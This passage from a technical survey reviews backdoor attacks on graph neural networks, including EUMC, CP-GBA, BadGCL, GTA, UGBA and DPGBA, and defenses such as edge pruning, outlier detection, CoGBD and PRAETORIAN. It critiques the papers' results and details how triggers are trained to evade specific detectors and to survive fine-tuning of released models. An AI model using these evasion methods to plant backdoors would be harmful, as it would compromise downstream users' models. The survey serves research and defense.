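| OGB-arxiv (40) | 2.5% | 68.4% | 63.7% | 68.8% | 83.8% |

The "no effect" column gives the score of a trigger that never changes a prediction. Each unchanged prediction matches exactly one of the possible targets, so with seven targets the average score is one in seven. Zhang and colleagues' random fixed trigger exactly matched the no-effect score on all six datasets.

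EUMC had the highest ASR on five datasets, and its clean accuracy was within 1.5 points of a clean model's. However, the table does not support the claim that generators fail because there are many classes. UGBA did badly on Flickr, which has seven classes, but far better on OGB-arxiv, which has 40. GTA beat EUMC's pool on Flickr, although edge pruning then reduced GTA's ASR to 15.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that unbalanced classes caused the weak results on Flickr.

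The comparison also leaves out the most obvious improvement to a generator, giving it the target class as an input. One network could then learn what the triggers for different classes have in common. Li and colleagues also didn't try a larger generator, though they attribute the existing generators' weakness to having too few parameters. On Flickr, a full pool contains 700,000 feature values (280 triggers, five nodes each, 500 features per node). They did choose all settings, including those of the baselines, by performance on validation data. The results show that EUMC is a good multi-target attack, but a generator built for several targets might match it.

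### A small set for an unknown training method

A poisoner may not know whether the victim will train the model with supervised, contrastive, or prompt learning. Contrastive learning first trains embeddings without labels by making two altered copies of the same data produce similar vectors. In prompt learning, the victim freezes a pretrained GNN and trains only a classifier and a prompt, which is a small addition to the input or its embedding.

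*Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, by two of the researchers behind EUMC, tested generators trained against a supervised surrogate. On Pubmed, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA reached ASRs of 88% to 93% against a supervised graph attention network. Their ASRs were only 20% to 38% against a prompt-based victim, roughly what guessing among three classes would give.

The paper's own attack, CP-GBA, uses a small set of triggers for one target class. The attacker collects five-node subgraphs around nodes of that class, computes their embeddings with a clean GCN, and groups them with K-means. The attacker then adds one representative of each group to the set. For each attacked node, the attacker picks the trigger whose node embeddings are most similar to that node's embedding.

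The surrogate is a frozen, pretrained encoder with a trainable prompt and classifier. The attacker alternates between training those two parts and improving the triggers. The attacker hopes that triggers optimized alongside prompts will transfer between tasks and models as prompts do.

Averaged over the three training methods, CP-GBA's ASR without a defense was 92% to 96% on four datasets, while the best generator on each dataset reached 63% to 73%. Edge pruning changed CP-GBA's averages by at most one percentage point. The next table shows the results with edge pruning for each training method.

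| Dataset | Attack | Supervised | Contrastive | Prompt-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | UGBA | 69% | 49% | 22% |
| | DPGBA | 72% | 13% | 59% |
| | CP-GBA | 97% | 92% | 98% |
| Facebook | UGBA | 80% | 95% | 56% |
| | DPGBA | 80% | 21% | 51% |
| | CP-GBA | 92% | 93% | 99% |
| OGB-arxiv | UGBA | 60% | 72% | 65% |
| | DPGBA | 58% | 76% | 74% |
| | CP-GBA | 87% | 93% | 94% |

CP-GBA is much more consistent, though UGBA slightly outperforms it on Facebook with contrastive learning. The near-perfect attack results for prompt learning are less alarming because, even without an attack, the models classified only about 30% of Cora's nodes and 28% of OGB-arxiv's correctly. Some high baseline ASRs are also misleading. On Pubmed with contrastive learning, GTA has an ASR of 100%, but clean accuracy fell from 84% to 20%, so the model was apparently assigning almost every node to the target class.

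The choice of surrogate may explain much of CP-GBA's lead. The surrogate's encoder was pretrained on Cora with GRACE, one of the two contrastive methods in the test, and the prompt-based victims also used an encoder pretrained on Cora. CP-GBA therefore trained its triggers on a model similar to the victims in two of the three training methods. A fair test of the trigger set would train UGBA's generator against the same surrogate, which the paper does not do.

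An ablation that varies CP-GBA's surrogate bears indirectly on this question. On Cora, the ASR was 95.5% with the best prompt method, 91.5% with GRACE and 83.7% with a supervised GCN. But the clean accuracies listed beside these figures are 34%, 77% and 82%, which suggests that the victims changed along with the surrogates. If so, the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the surrogate.

The paper also makes a theoretical argument for transfer, on the grounds that a sufficiently powerful GNN can produce any embedding, so some "bridge graph" must produce the one the attacker wants. The proof then asserts that this graph consists of the original graph plus a trigger, without showing that a five-node trigger is enough. Even a complete proof would apply equally to triggers from a generator.

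The CP-GBA paper tested sets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 triggers on Cora and found almost no difference in ASR. Twenty triggers are therefore enough, and fewer might be too, since the paper didn't test a smaller set. Testing a single trigger would have been especially useful, because CP-GBA would then be an optimized fixed-trigger attack.

### One trigger for a model that keeps learning

Some models learn tasks in sequence, such as recognizing new groups of classes as a citation network grows. Training on a new task tends to erase what the model learned earlier, so continual-learning systems use countermeasures such as retraining on stored summaries of old data. *BadGCL* examines whether a backdoor planted during the first task can survive all the later ones. The attacker fully controls training on the first task but has no access afterward.

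Besides making BadGCL's single fixed trigger effective, the attacker tries to make learning the backdoor resemble learning the first task, so that the system's protection against forgetting covers both. Let $q_0$ be the cosine similarity between the gradient for learning the backdoor and the gradient for the clean task. Let $q_1, \dots, q_R$ be the backdoor gradient's similarities to gradients from random subsets of clean data. The additional loss is

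$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}} = -\log \frac{\exp(q_0/\tau)}{\sum_{r=0}^{R}\exp(q_r/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. With $\tau = 0.5$, $q_0 = 0.6$ and one random subset at $q_1 = 0.1$, the loss is 0.31. If both similarities were 0.1, it would be 0.69. A further loss encourages the trigger to shift a node's embedding in a consistent direction and by a consistent amount from layer to layer. With the trigger fixed, the attacker briefly fine-tunes the model to plant the backdoor.

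The paper's main theorem relies on writing the backdoor loss as the clean first-task loss plus the gap between the two, so the backdoor survives if the system keeps the clean loss low and the gap stays small. The bound on the gap grows as the parameters move further during later training. The paper does not estimate the bound's constants, so the theorem explains how persistence could arise but does not predict how much to expect. The gradient objective also has a weakness, because the attacker measures the clean gradient after training on clean data, when it should be close to zero and its direction may be mostly noise.

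The experiments are more persuasive. They use CoraFull, a citation dataset, split into 35 tasks of two classes each, with only the first task poisoned. The table shows results after the last task for PDGNNs, a system that replays summaries of old data. In the easier test, the model is given each node's task and chooses between two classes. In the harder test, it chooses among all 70.

| Attack | ASR, 2 choices | ASR, 70 choices | Clean accuracy, 70 choices |
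|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.1% |
| Random fixed subgraph | 55.4% | 3.1% | 13.8% |
| GTA | 49.8% | 3.1% | 16.4% |
| UGBA | 54.5% | 3.1% | 15.9% |
| BadGCL | 99.5% | 98.7% | 77.9% |

With two choices, an ASR near 50% is about what chance would give, so the older backdoors had essentially disappeared, including GTA's, which had started at 100%. BadGCL's backdoor survived, and its success did not depend on which task came first. When the team shuffled the tasks of another dataset, Reddit, and poisoned whichever came first, the ASR with all classes as choices still averaged 93.0%. Against TPP, a system that keeps separate parameters for each task, the ASR stayed at 100% because later training doesn't change the parameters that hold the backdoor.

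These results show that continual training does not reliably remove a backdoor, but they do not show that a shared trigger lasts longer than a generated one. The random subgraph was also the same for every input, and continual training erased it just as thoroughly. When the team removed the gradient objective in a test on OGB-Products, the backdoor persisted only weakly. That objective therefore seems to matter more than using one trigger, and an attacker could also add it to a generator's loss.

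The low clean accuracies are another reason for doubt, because poisoning part of one of the 35 tasks should not reduce average accuracy across all tasks from 78% to 16%. The adapted baselines seem to have disrupted continual learning itself, so the models forgot the backdoor along with nearly everything else. *BadGCL* acknowledges that the graph attacks among its baselines were designed for models that are trained only once.

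### Is choosing from a pool still adaptive?

EUMC's trigger depends on the node under attack, so it is adaptive by the definition $\Delta_i = g(x_i)$, but $g$ is more restricted than a generator because it can return at most 40 different triggers per class. Matching the trigger to the node appears to matter, since picking a random trigger from the right class lowered the average ASR on Flickr from 89.4% to 69.8%. The results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 points for random selection, but the average also fell by 12 to 15 points in both tests with a defense.

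EUMC also gains little from repeating a familiar pattern, because with up to 280 triggers and 300 poisoned nodes on Flickr, each trigger appears in the training data only about once on average. CP-GBA repeats its triggers more, but the paper includes no test of random selection, so it is unclear how much the matching contributes. Only BadGCL uses a truly fixed trigger, so the evidence for EUMC and CP-GBA doesn't contradict the measured advantage of adaptive triggers over fixed ones.

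A generator still works well for an attacker who has one target class and can roughly imitate the victim's training. UGBA reaches 99.7% on Flickr in that case, which leaves almost no room for improvement. EUMC suits an attacker who wants to decide later which of many labels a node will receive, and CP-GBA suits one who cannot predict the training method. With BadGCL, the attacker must control the start of training, but afterward keeps only one subgraph and can attach it to any node without running a generator or searching a pool.

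## Are generated triggers harder to detect than fixed ones?

A fixed trigger gives defenders the same pattern to look for in every triggered input, so Xi and colleagues expected GTA's adaptive triggers to be harder to detect as well as more effective. Their test of one defense, which inspects the trained model, supports this. But GTA did badly against simpler defenses that inspect the graph, and later attackers had to train their generators to evade those defenses one at a time.

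### Searching a model for shortcuts

Neural Cleanse, a defense designed for image classifiers, checks a suspicious model without any triggered inputs. For each class, the defender searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign all inputs to that class. If the model has a backdoor, this change should be unusually small for the target class, because a small trigger is already enough to cause that prediction.

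Xi and colleagues adapted this search to graphs. The defender replaces a subgraph $g$ of each graph with a candidate trigger $g_t$. The cost $\Delta(g_t, g)$ is the sum of the absolute differences between their edges and features. If three entries change from (1, 0, 2) to (1, 3, 1), for example, the cost is 0 + 3 + 1 = 4. The minimum perturbation cost for class $y$ is

$$\min_{g_t} \sum_{G} \min_{g \subset G} \Delta(g_t, g) \quad \text{subject to every altered graph being classified as } y$$

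where the sum covers the graphs from other classes.

The experiment used a GNN pretrained on ChEMBL, a database of molecules, and applied to Toxicant, with 100 graphs from each of Toxicant's two classes. It compared a clean model with models backdoored by GTA and by the two optimized fixed triggers, BL-I and BL-II. The search was run in three ways, because a defender can look for one trigger shared by all graphs or let the candidate trigger vary from graph to graph.

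A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, then checked whether the target class had lower costs than the other class. The null hypothesis was that it did, as a backdoor would imply, so a small p-value is evidence against this sign of a backdoor. A large p-value means the data are compatible with it.

| What the search allows | Clean model | BL-I | BL-II | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
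| One trigger for all graphs | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 | 0.18 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Same edges, features vary | 5.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.0 | 0.26 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Edges and features vary | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.17 | 0.084 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

The p-values for GTA are all below 0.001, like those for the clean model, while those for the fixed triggers are all above 0.08. The search therefore separated the fixed-trigger models from the clean one but missed GTA. Xi and colleagues suggest that this is because a GTA model has no single shortcut to the target class. Each graph may have its own, so no small change works for all of them.

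This explains the first row better than the third, where the search missed GTA even though it could find a different shortcut for each graph. One possible reason is that even in a clean model, small changes can flip an individual graph's label, so the backdoor's shortcuts no longer stand out. The fixed triggers' p-values also fell in the third row, which fits this explanation.

The test also relies on knowing which class is the target. The clean model's small p-values imply that its other class was easier to reach, at least in part, so a defender who tested both classes might have suspected the clean model too.

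### Pruning dissimilar edges

GTA's advantage disappeared when the defender examined edges instead. In *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, the defender computes the cosine similarity between the features of the two nodes each edge connects, then removes the 10% of edges with the lowest similarity. A stricter version also discards the labels of the nodes on those edges, since the attacker may have assigned some of them. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on OGB-arxiv with 2,400 poisoned nodes, averaged over five runs.

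| Defense | SBA-Samp | SBA-Gen | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 70.8% | 94.8% |
| Pruning | 8.9% | 31.2% | 1.4% |
| Pruning and discarding labels | 3.2% | 15.3% | 0.04% |

Pruning almost eliminated GTA's attack success, but the random SBA-Gen trigger kept nearly half of its success. GTA's generator is trained only for attack success, so it can produce features very different from the neighboring node's. According to Zhang, Dai and colleagues, the random triggers' features are based on the mean and spread of the clean data, which makes some of their edges look ordinary.

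This reversal did not appear in the paper's main test, which used 10 to 160 poisoned nodes and three victim architectures. After pruning, GTA's ASR was 17.6% on Cora and 28.1% on Pubmed, compared with 19.6% and 22.1% for SBA-Gen. Both were at or near zero on Flickr and OGB-arxiv. GTA was not consistently harder or easier to stop than SBA-Gen's random trigger.

The pruning defense reduces accuracy only slightly. It lowered the backdoored models' clean accuracy by about one percentage point in the test with 2,400 poisoned nodes, and lowered accuracy by about three points on a graph with no attack.

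### UGBA's similarity penalty

UGBA's generator has to make triggers whose edges survive pruning. Its loss therefore includes a penalty for every trigger edge whose similarity is below a threshold $T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{v_i \in V}\ \sum_{(v_j, v_k) \in E_i} \max\big(0,\ T - \cos(x_j, x_k)\big)$$

Here $E_i$ contains the edges inside the trigger for node $v_i$ and the edge that attaches the trigger to $v_i$. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and a trigger has three edges with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The first edge adds nothing, the second adds 0.2 and the third adds 0.5, for a penalty of 0.7. Raising the first similarity further would not lower the penalty, so the generator can use any remaining freedom to make the attack succeed. The penalty covers all nodes in the training graph, as does the generator's main loss.

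An adaptive trigger has an advantage when a defense checks feature similarity. Suppose two nodes have the features (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best fixed trigger for both has features (1, 1), but its cosine similarity to each node is only 0.71, which fails a threshold of 0.8. A generator can instead give each node a trigger that resembles it.

The penalty worked as intended. These are the ASRs from the main test:

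| Dataset | GTA, no defense | GTA, pruning | UGBA, no defense | UGBA, pruning | UGBA, pruning and discarding labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 90.3% | 17.6% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 95.3% |
| Pubmed | 86.6% | 28.1% | 92.3% | 92.9% | 93.1% |
| Flickr | 88.6% | 0.0% | 97.4% | 90.3% | 96.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 75.0% | 0.01% | 96.6% | 93.1% | 91.0% |

UGBA stayed above 90% in every case. In an ablation on Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, removing the penalty greatly reduced UGBA's success against pruning with discarded labels. In a plot of edge similarities on OGB-arxiv, UGBA's trigger edges fall among the clean edges, while GTA's have much lower similarity.

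UGBA also had an ASR above 95% on Flickr and OGB-arxiv against GNNGuard, a GNN that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes. But when *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* repeated the test on the smaller Cora and PubMed graphs, GNNGuard reduced UGBA's ASR to 13.2% and 8.3%.

### DPGBA and outlier detection

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a feature vector, so UGBA's triggers could still have extreme features. Zhang, Dai and colleagues tested whether a defender could use this. They trained DOMINANT, an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs a graph, on the poisoned data. Autoencoders are usually worse at reconstructing unusual nodes, so they removed the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors, both before training the model and when attacking it.

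On Pubmed, this reduced GTA's ASR from 86.6% to 0% and UGBA's from 92.3% to 0%. SBA-Gen went only from 32.0% to 31.7%. The random trigger was harder to detect than either generator's triggers, but it was also much less effective. (Even a clean model should mistake a few Pubmed nodes for the target class, so an ASR of exactly 0% suggests that the count treats every removed trigger as a failed attack.)

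The attack that Zhang, Dai and colleagues designed, DPGBA, trains the generator against a detector network. Let $f_d$ be this detector's estimate of the probability that a node is real. The two networks compete over

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{v \in V_s} \log f_d(v) + \sum_{g \in T_P} \log\big(1 - f_d(g)\big)$$

where $V_s$ is a set of clean nodes and $T_P$ is the set of triggers. The detector is trained to raise this value and the generator to lower it. If the detector gives a trigger a 10% chance of being real, the second term is log 0.9, or about −0.11. If the generator improves the trigger until the detector gives it a 50% chance, the term falls to −0.69.

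The clean nodes in $V_s$ must be typical because real datasets contain outliers, and a generator could copy those to fool a detector trained on all nodes. Zhang, Dai and colleagues therefore use only nodes with an ordinary reconstruction error. They select these nodes with DOMINANT, which they also use in their main defense test, so DPGBA may have an advantage in that test. They report that DPGBA's triggers also get past several other outlier detectors.

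Constraining triggers to resemble ordinary nodes makes them harder for a model to memorize, so DPGBA needs the embedding loss described earlier to perform as well as GTA and UGBA.

DPGBA also gives more weight to nodes that are hard to attack. A node's weight is $e^{-p}$, where $p$ is the probability the surrogate model assigns to the target class once the trigger is in place. A node with $p = 0.9$ has a weight of 0.41, and one with $p = 0.1$ has a weight of 0.90.

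With these additions, DPGBA's ASR under outlier detection was 92% to 95% on the four datasets, while GTA's and UGBA's were 0% on all four. In the ablation, the defense eliminated almost all of DPGBA's triggers when DPGBA was trained without the detector.

### One evasion at a time

DPGBA drops UGBA's similarity penalty, so the older pruning defense may work against it. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* tested both generators against both defenses, with a graph convolutional network as the victim model.

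| Dataset | UGBA, no defense | UGBA, pruning | UGBA, outlier detection | DPGBA, no defense | DPGBA, pruning | DPGBA, outlier detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 99.6% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 96.6% | 20.8% | 94.1% |
| Pubmed | 99.5% | 100.0% | 23.5% | 99.0% | 40.7% | 99.6% |
| Flickr | 98.8% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 91.7% | 99.3% |
| OGB-arxiv | 99.1% | 92.7% | 0.04% | 96.8% | 0.2% | 96.9% |

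Each generator got past the defense it was designed to evade but, except for DPGBA on Flickr, did much worse against the other defense. A defender could try using both defenses. An attacker could also add both constraints to one generator, but these results don't show how much this would reduce the attack's success.

The results also depend on when the defender acts. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* applied pruning and outlier detection only to the training data. DPGBA's attack success rate stayed above 90% on all four datasets after pruning, and GTA's was 98.5% on Cora after outlier detection, where Zhang, Dai and colleagues had measured 0%. If the defender cleans only the training data, triggers remain intact at test time and can activate any backdoor that survived.

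### Plausible values

A trigger can pass statistical tests and still contain impossible values. A feature that counts an atom's bonds, for example, cannot be 3.7 or 900. Dong and colleagues designed ABARC to avoid such values by keeping each feature within its normal range and of the right type, such as a whole number. ABARC also limits how much the trigger changes the graph or node overall.

ABARC adapts its triggers with a formula instead of a trained generator. For graph classification, it changes the features of randomly chosen nodes but not the edges. For node classification, it changes important features of the node under attack and prunes some of its edges so that its neighbors have less influence.

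Dong and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse did not detect ABARC. Its attack success rate also stayed above 94% under randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many randomly altered copies of a graph and combines the results. Earlier attacks had success rates more than seven percentage points lower.

Xi and colleagues tested GTA under a stricter plausibility standard by requiring altered Android apps to still run. The attacker could only make two kinds of change, adding function calls that do nothing and increasing the counts of certain instructions. GTA's ASR was 96.2% with these limits and 100% without them. The team installed the altered apps and checked that they worked, but acknowledged that a defender could decompile an app and remove the useless calls.

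### A defense based on local consistency

Two papers from May 2026 try to end this contest by targeting something every successful trigger must do. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* starts from feature-based homophily, the similarity between a node's features and the average features of its neighbors. The paper argues that an effective trigger must push a node toward the target class, and that this direction usually conflicts with the node's surroundings. The averages on OGB-arxiv fit this argument:

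| Attack | Clean nodes | Poisoned nodes | Trigger nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.83 | 0.58 | −0.10 |
| UGBA | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| DPGBA | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The paper also states a theorem that any effective attack makes the average homophily of backdoored nodes lower than that of clean nodes. For attacks that add subgraphs, the proof assumes that the attack lowers homophily by some margin, which is most of what it needs to show. The proof also compares poisoned nodes with the same nodes before the attack, while the theorem compares them with other nodes. An attacker who selected nodes with unusually high homophily might therefore avoid the gap.

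The paper describes a tradeoff for trigger nodes between resembling the poisoned node and resembling the rest of the trigger. Suppose a trigger node has a similarity of 0.9 to the poisoned node and 0.3 to each of two other trigger nodes. Its average similarity is 0.5, and raising the first value to 1 increases the average only to 0.53. To raise it much further, the generator would have to make the node consistent with all its neighbors.

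That is less of an obstacle than the paper suggests. UGBA's penalty also covers the edges inside the trigger, whereas the paper treats it as covering only the edge between the trigger and the poisoned node. If all of a trigger node's edges have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, the node's similarity to the average of its neighbors is also at least 0.8. This may be why UGBA's trigger nodes come so close to the clean average in the table.

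The CoGBD defense uses more than this one measure. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct each node's features and the average features of its neighbors, and also compares the two. The defender flags the 3% of nodes with the largest combined error. Flagged nodes without labels are suspected triggers, so the defender removes their edges. Flagged nodes with labels are suspected poisoned nodes, so the defender trains the final model to be less confident in those labels. More suspicious nodes are meant to affect this training more, but the printed formula for the suspicion score has the wrong sign.

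On OGB-arxiv, removing the defense's homophily comparison raised DPGBA's attack success rate from 0.06% to 79.3%. Removing its reconstruction of neighbors' features raised the rate almost as much, to 78.5%, so homophily alone does not explain the defense's success.

### The attacker's dilemma

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* presents PRAETORIAN, a defense based on how much influence a trigger needs. If a node's real neighbors push its prediction toward the correct class with a total strength of 10, an attacker could overcome them with one trigger node of strength 11 or ten of strength 1.1 each. The paper argues that the single node will have an unusual effect on its neighbors, while the ten will have to form an unusually regular pattern.

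PRAETORIAN measures both signs. For external influence, the defender hides a node's features and measures how much its neighbors' predictions change. For internal correlation, an autoencoder tries to reconstruct the hidden features from the surrounding nodes. The score is the inverse of the error,

$$S_{\text{int}}(i) = \frac{1}{\big(1 - \cos(x_i, x_i')\big)^3}$$

where $x_i'$ is the reconstruction. A cosine of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and a cosine of 0.9 gives 1,000. Trigger nodes should score highly because the autoencoder memorizes the pattern they share.

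The two scores complement each other. On OGB-arxiv, using only the external influence score reduced GTA's ASR to 0.01% but left DPGBA's at 92.7%. Using only the internal correlation score reduced DPGBA's ASR to 0.02% but left GTA's at 96.0%.

The defender combines the scores and looks for a clear gap between ordinary and suspicious nodes. If there is one, they remove the suspicious nodes and train the model not to give them the target label. This training step accounts for much of the defense's effect, since removing the nodes and retraining without it left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 66.1%.

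The table shows the ASR before and after each of the two new defenses. The papers poisoned different numbers of nodes on Cora and Pubmed, so small differences between the columns mean little.

| Attack | Dataset | CoGBD | PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Cora | 99.8% → 0.0% | 97.9% → 0.4% |
| | Pubmed | 97.4% → 0.9% | 94.5% → 0.3% |
| | Flickr | 100.0% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 0.0% |
| | OGB-arxiv | 92.7% → 0.0% | 93.7% → 0.0% |
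| UGBA | Cora | 99.6% → 0.0% | 94.1% → 0.9% |
| | Pubmed | 99.5% → 1.1% | 91.8% → 3.7% |
| | Flickr | 98.8% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 0.0% |
| | OGB-arxiv | 99.1% → 2.9% | 99.0% → 0.1% |
| DPGBA | Cora | 96.6% → 0.0% | 94.4% → 0.2% |
| | Pubmed | 99.0% → 0.0% | 95.2% → 2.2% |
| | Flickr | 100.0% → 0.0% | 91.7% → 0.0% |
| | OGB-arxiv | 96.8% → 0.1% | 92.3% → 0.0% |

Both defenses almost eliminated all three attacks, with little loss of clean accuracy. But none of these generators had been trained against the defense it was tested on, and UGBA and DPGBA show how much such training can change the results.

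### Attackers who know the defense

The CoGBD paper varies the number of poisoned nodes and the size of the trigger, but it does not let the attacker retrain against the defense. Its largest test also stays just within the number of nodes the defender flags. On OGB-arxiv, 1,017 poisoned nodes plus three trigger nodes for each total 4,068, and the defender flags 3% of the training graph, or about 4,160 nodes.

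The PRAETORIAN paper also tests attackers who adapt to the defense. In one test, the attacker uses a single trigger node, which leaves no internal pattern, and attaches it only to nodes already in the target class, which makes its influence harder to see. With 10 poisoned nodes, this version of UGBA had an ASR of 92.2% without the defense and 6.8% with it. The highest ASR with the defense for any attack of this kind was 18.1%, from a version of DPGBA that reached only 53.7% without it.

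In another test, the attacker added random noise to the trigger features and poisoned more nodes. Reaching an attack success rate of 80% then required at least 80 poisoned nodes or a very large trigger, and it lowered clean accuracy by at least 10 percentage points.

The paper concludes from these two results that an attacker must accept either a low ASR or a large loss of accuracy. However, the second result comes from SBA's random triggers, so it does not show that a trained generator would cause the same loss.

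The most relevant test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defense when searching for triggers. The paper reports that the ASR was close to 0% and the defender still found over 90% of the poisoned nodes. This is stronger evidence than there is for any other defense discussed here, but it comes from the defense's own designers. The theory behind the defense shows that an effective trigger must have some influence, but ordinary neighbors have influence too, and an attacker might spread the trigger's influence across both scores so that it doesn't stand out in either.

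An attacker might find it harder to evade both new defenses at once, because CoGBD flags nodes that are hard to reconstruct, while PRAETORIAN's internal score flags nodes that are easy to reconstruct when hidden. Making triggers more predictable might therefore help an attacker evade CoGBD but make PRAETORIAN more likely to detect them, though neither paper tests this.

Averaged over the four datasets, PRAETORIAN identified 84% of the nodes in SBA's random fixed triggers, compared with 88% for GTA's generated triggers, 96% for UGBA's and 97% for DPGBA's. The generated triggers were thus slightly easier to find. An optimized fixed trigger such as BL-II would be a better comparison, but among these experiments only Xi and colleagues' Neural Cleanse test includes one.

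## Why can a backdoor survive a new classifier and fine-tuning?

In GTA, the attacker releases a pretrained GNN for others to reuse, without knowing what classifier a user will add or how they will train the model. In partial tuning, the user trains only the classifier. In full tuning, they also train the GNN further. Either way, the backdoor has to work with a classifier that the user adds after the attacker has planted the backdoor.

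Reuse of this kind is common. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports that 2,220 machine-learning projects active on GitHub in 2016, over 13.7% of the total, included at least one of five popular pretrained image models.

### Why nearby embeddings get the same label

The new classifier receives only a graph's embedding. If a triggered graph had exactly the same embedding as a clean graph of the target class, any classifier would give both the same label. GTA's attack loss brings the embeddings close together without making them equal, so whether the backdoor survives depends on how far the clean graph's embedding is from the new classifier's decision boundary.

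For a linear classifier, this room is easy to calculate. Let $z'$ be the embedding of a clean target-class graph and $z$ that of a triggered graph. Let $s(z) = w \cdot z + b$ be the target class's score minus the score of a rival class. Then

$$s(z) \;\ge\; s(z') - \|w\|\,\|z - z'\|$$

If the target class scores 3 higher than its rival on the clean graph and $w$ has length 2, it also scores higher for every embedding within 1.5 of the clean graph's embedding. Ordinary training by the user tends to move the boundary away from the clean target-class graphs, which can make the backdoor more reliable.

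The attacker must know where the target class's embeddings lie, so GTA needs labeled samples from the user's task. Later attacks work without these samples.

### A public model pretrained on ChEMBL

Xi and colleagues tested GTA on a public five-layer GCN that others had pretrained on 456,000 ChEMBL molecules to predict the results of 1,310 kinds of biochemical assay. After planting the backdoor, they added a one-layer classifier and fine-tuned the whole system on 40% of the downstream dataset, which is about 4,100 molecules for Toxicant.

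The table shows the ASR for different amounts of downstream data available to the attacker. BL-II is the better of the two optimized fixed triggers. The "small model" columns give GTA's results on two-layer GCNs that the team pretrained on the other molecule dataset.

| Attacker's share | BL-II, Toxicant | GTA, Toxicant | GTA, Toxicant, small model | GTA, AIDS | GTA, AIDS, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
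| 0.2% | 78.8% | 92.5% | 94.3% | 94.4% | 91.4% |
| 1% | 86.0% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 5% | 94.1% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GTA needed very little data. A 0.2% share is about 21 molecules for Toxicant, perhaps three of them in the target class, and only four for AIDS. The fixed trigger gained more from additional data, so GTA's lead on Toxicant shrank from 13.7 points to 5.1. GTA lowered clean accuracy on Toxicant by at most 0.4 points.

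Xi and colleagues conclude that the attack is slightly more effective on the public model, perhaps because that model's embeddings transfer better to new tasks. As an example, they cite BL-II's rise from 86.1% to 94.1% on AIDS, but their tables list those figures under Toxicant. GTA itself did better on the public model for AIDS with small samples, but worse for Toxicant at every sample size. The models also differ in depth, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

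An attacker would also need chemically valid molecules. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) reports that attacks that edit only the graph succeed much less often once a system rejects chemically invalid inputs. The paper's own attack uses valid triggers and kept a high attack success rate (ASR) on GROVER, a large pretrained molecular model, after fine-tuning.

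### Changing the classifier

Xi and colleagues then replaced the one-layer classifier on Toxicant with naive Bayes, random forest and gradient boosting classifiers. Naive Bayes treats each number in the embedding as independent evidence for a class. The other two combine many decision trees, which compare individual numbers with thresholds.

| Classifier | Clean model's accuracy | BL-II's ASR | GTA's ASR |
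|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 94.1% | 86.0% | 96.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 95.4% | 92.4% | 99.5% |
| Gradient boosting | 97.4% | 89.3% | 94.0% |
| Random forest | 97.4% | 88.0% | 90.1% |

"Graph Backdoor" reports that GTA's ASR varies by less than 9.4%, the spread between naive Bayes and the random forest. Replacing the one-layer classifier changes ASR by at most 6.3 points. The random forest also reduced GTA's lead over BL-II from 10.4 points to 2.1, so the choice of classifier affects the advantage of adaptive triggers more than it affects the backdoor itself.

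To explain why the attack carries over, Xi and colleagues use an argument from Ji and colleagues. Let $\tilde G$ be a triggered graph and let the averages run over clean graphs of the target class. The two distances are

$$\Delta_f = \big\|f_\theta(\tilde G) - \mathbb{E}\,f_\theta(G)\big\|, \qquad \Delta_{h \circ f} = \big\|h(f_\theta(\tilde G)) - \mathbb{E}\,h(f_\theta(G))\big\|$$

The classifier $h$ is "pseudo-linear" if the distance between its outputs is proportional to the distance between the embeddings it receives. Halving the distance between embeddings then halves the distance between outputs, so an attacker who works only on embeddings also moves the prediction toward the target class. Xi and colleagues argue that simple classifiers tend to behave this way.

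This condition is sufficient for the attack to carry over, but not necessary. Suppose a classifier assigns the target label whenever the first coordinate exceeds 3. Moving a triggered graph from 0 to 2 leaves the output unchanged, while moving it to 4 flips the label. The attack succeeds even though the change in output is not proportional to the distance moved. A random forest is built from such thresholds, and GTA still reached 90.1% against it.

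The argument could fail if the target class consists of separate groups. Suppose the target class has graphs at (0, 0) and (10, 0), and another class lies between them at (5, 0). A triggered graph at (0, 0) is 0 and 10 away from the target graphs, and one at (5, 0) is 5 away from each. The attack loss averages these distances, so it is 5 in both cases, and the attacker's training doesn't favor either position. But a classifier flexible enough to separate the classes would assign the graph at (5, 0) to the other class. A real target class might well have separate groups, because molecules can be toxic for unrelated reasons.

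Even a successful trigger may not place a graph among the target class's clean graphs. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *No Matter What You Do*, observe that triggered graphs form a separate dense region near the target class's cluster. A flexible classifier could separate the two, but the user has no triggered graphs to train on, so training would not favor a boundary between them.

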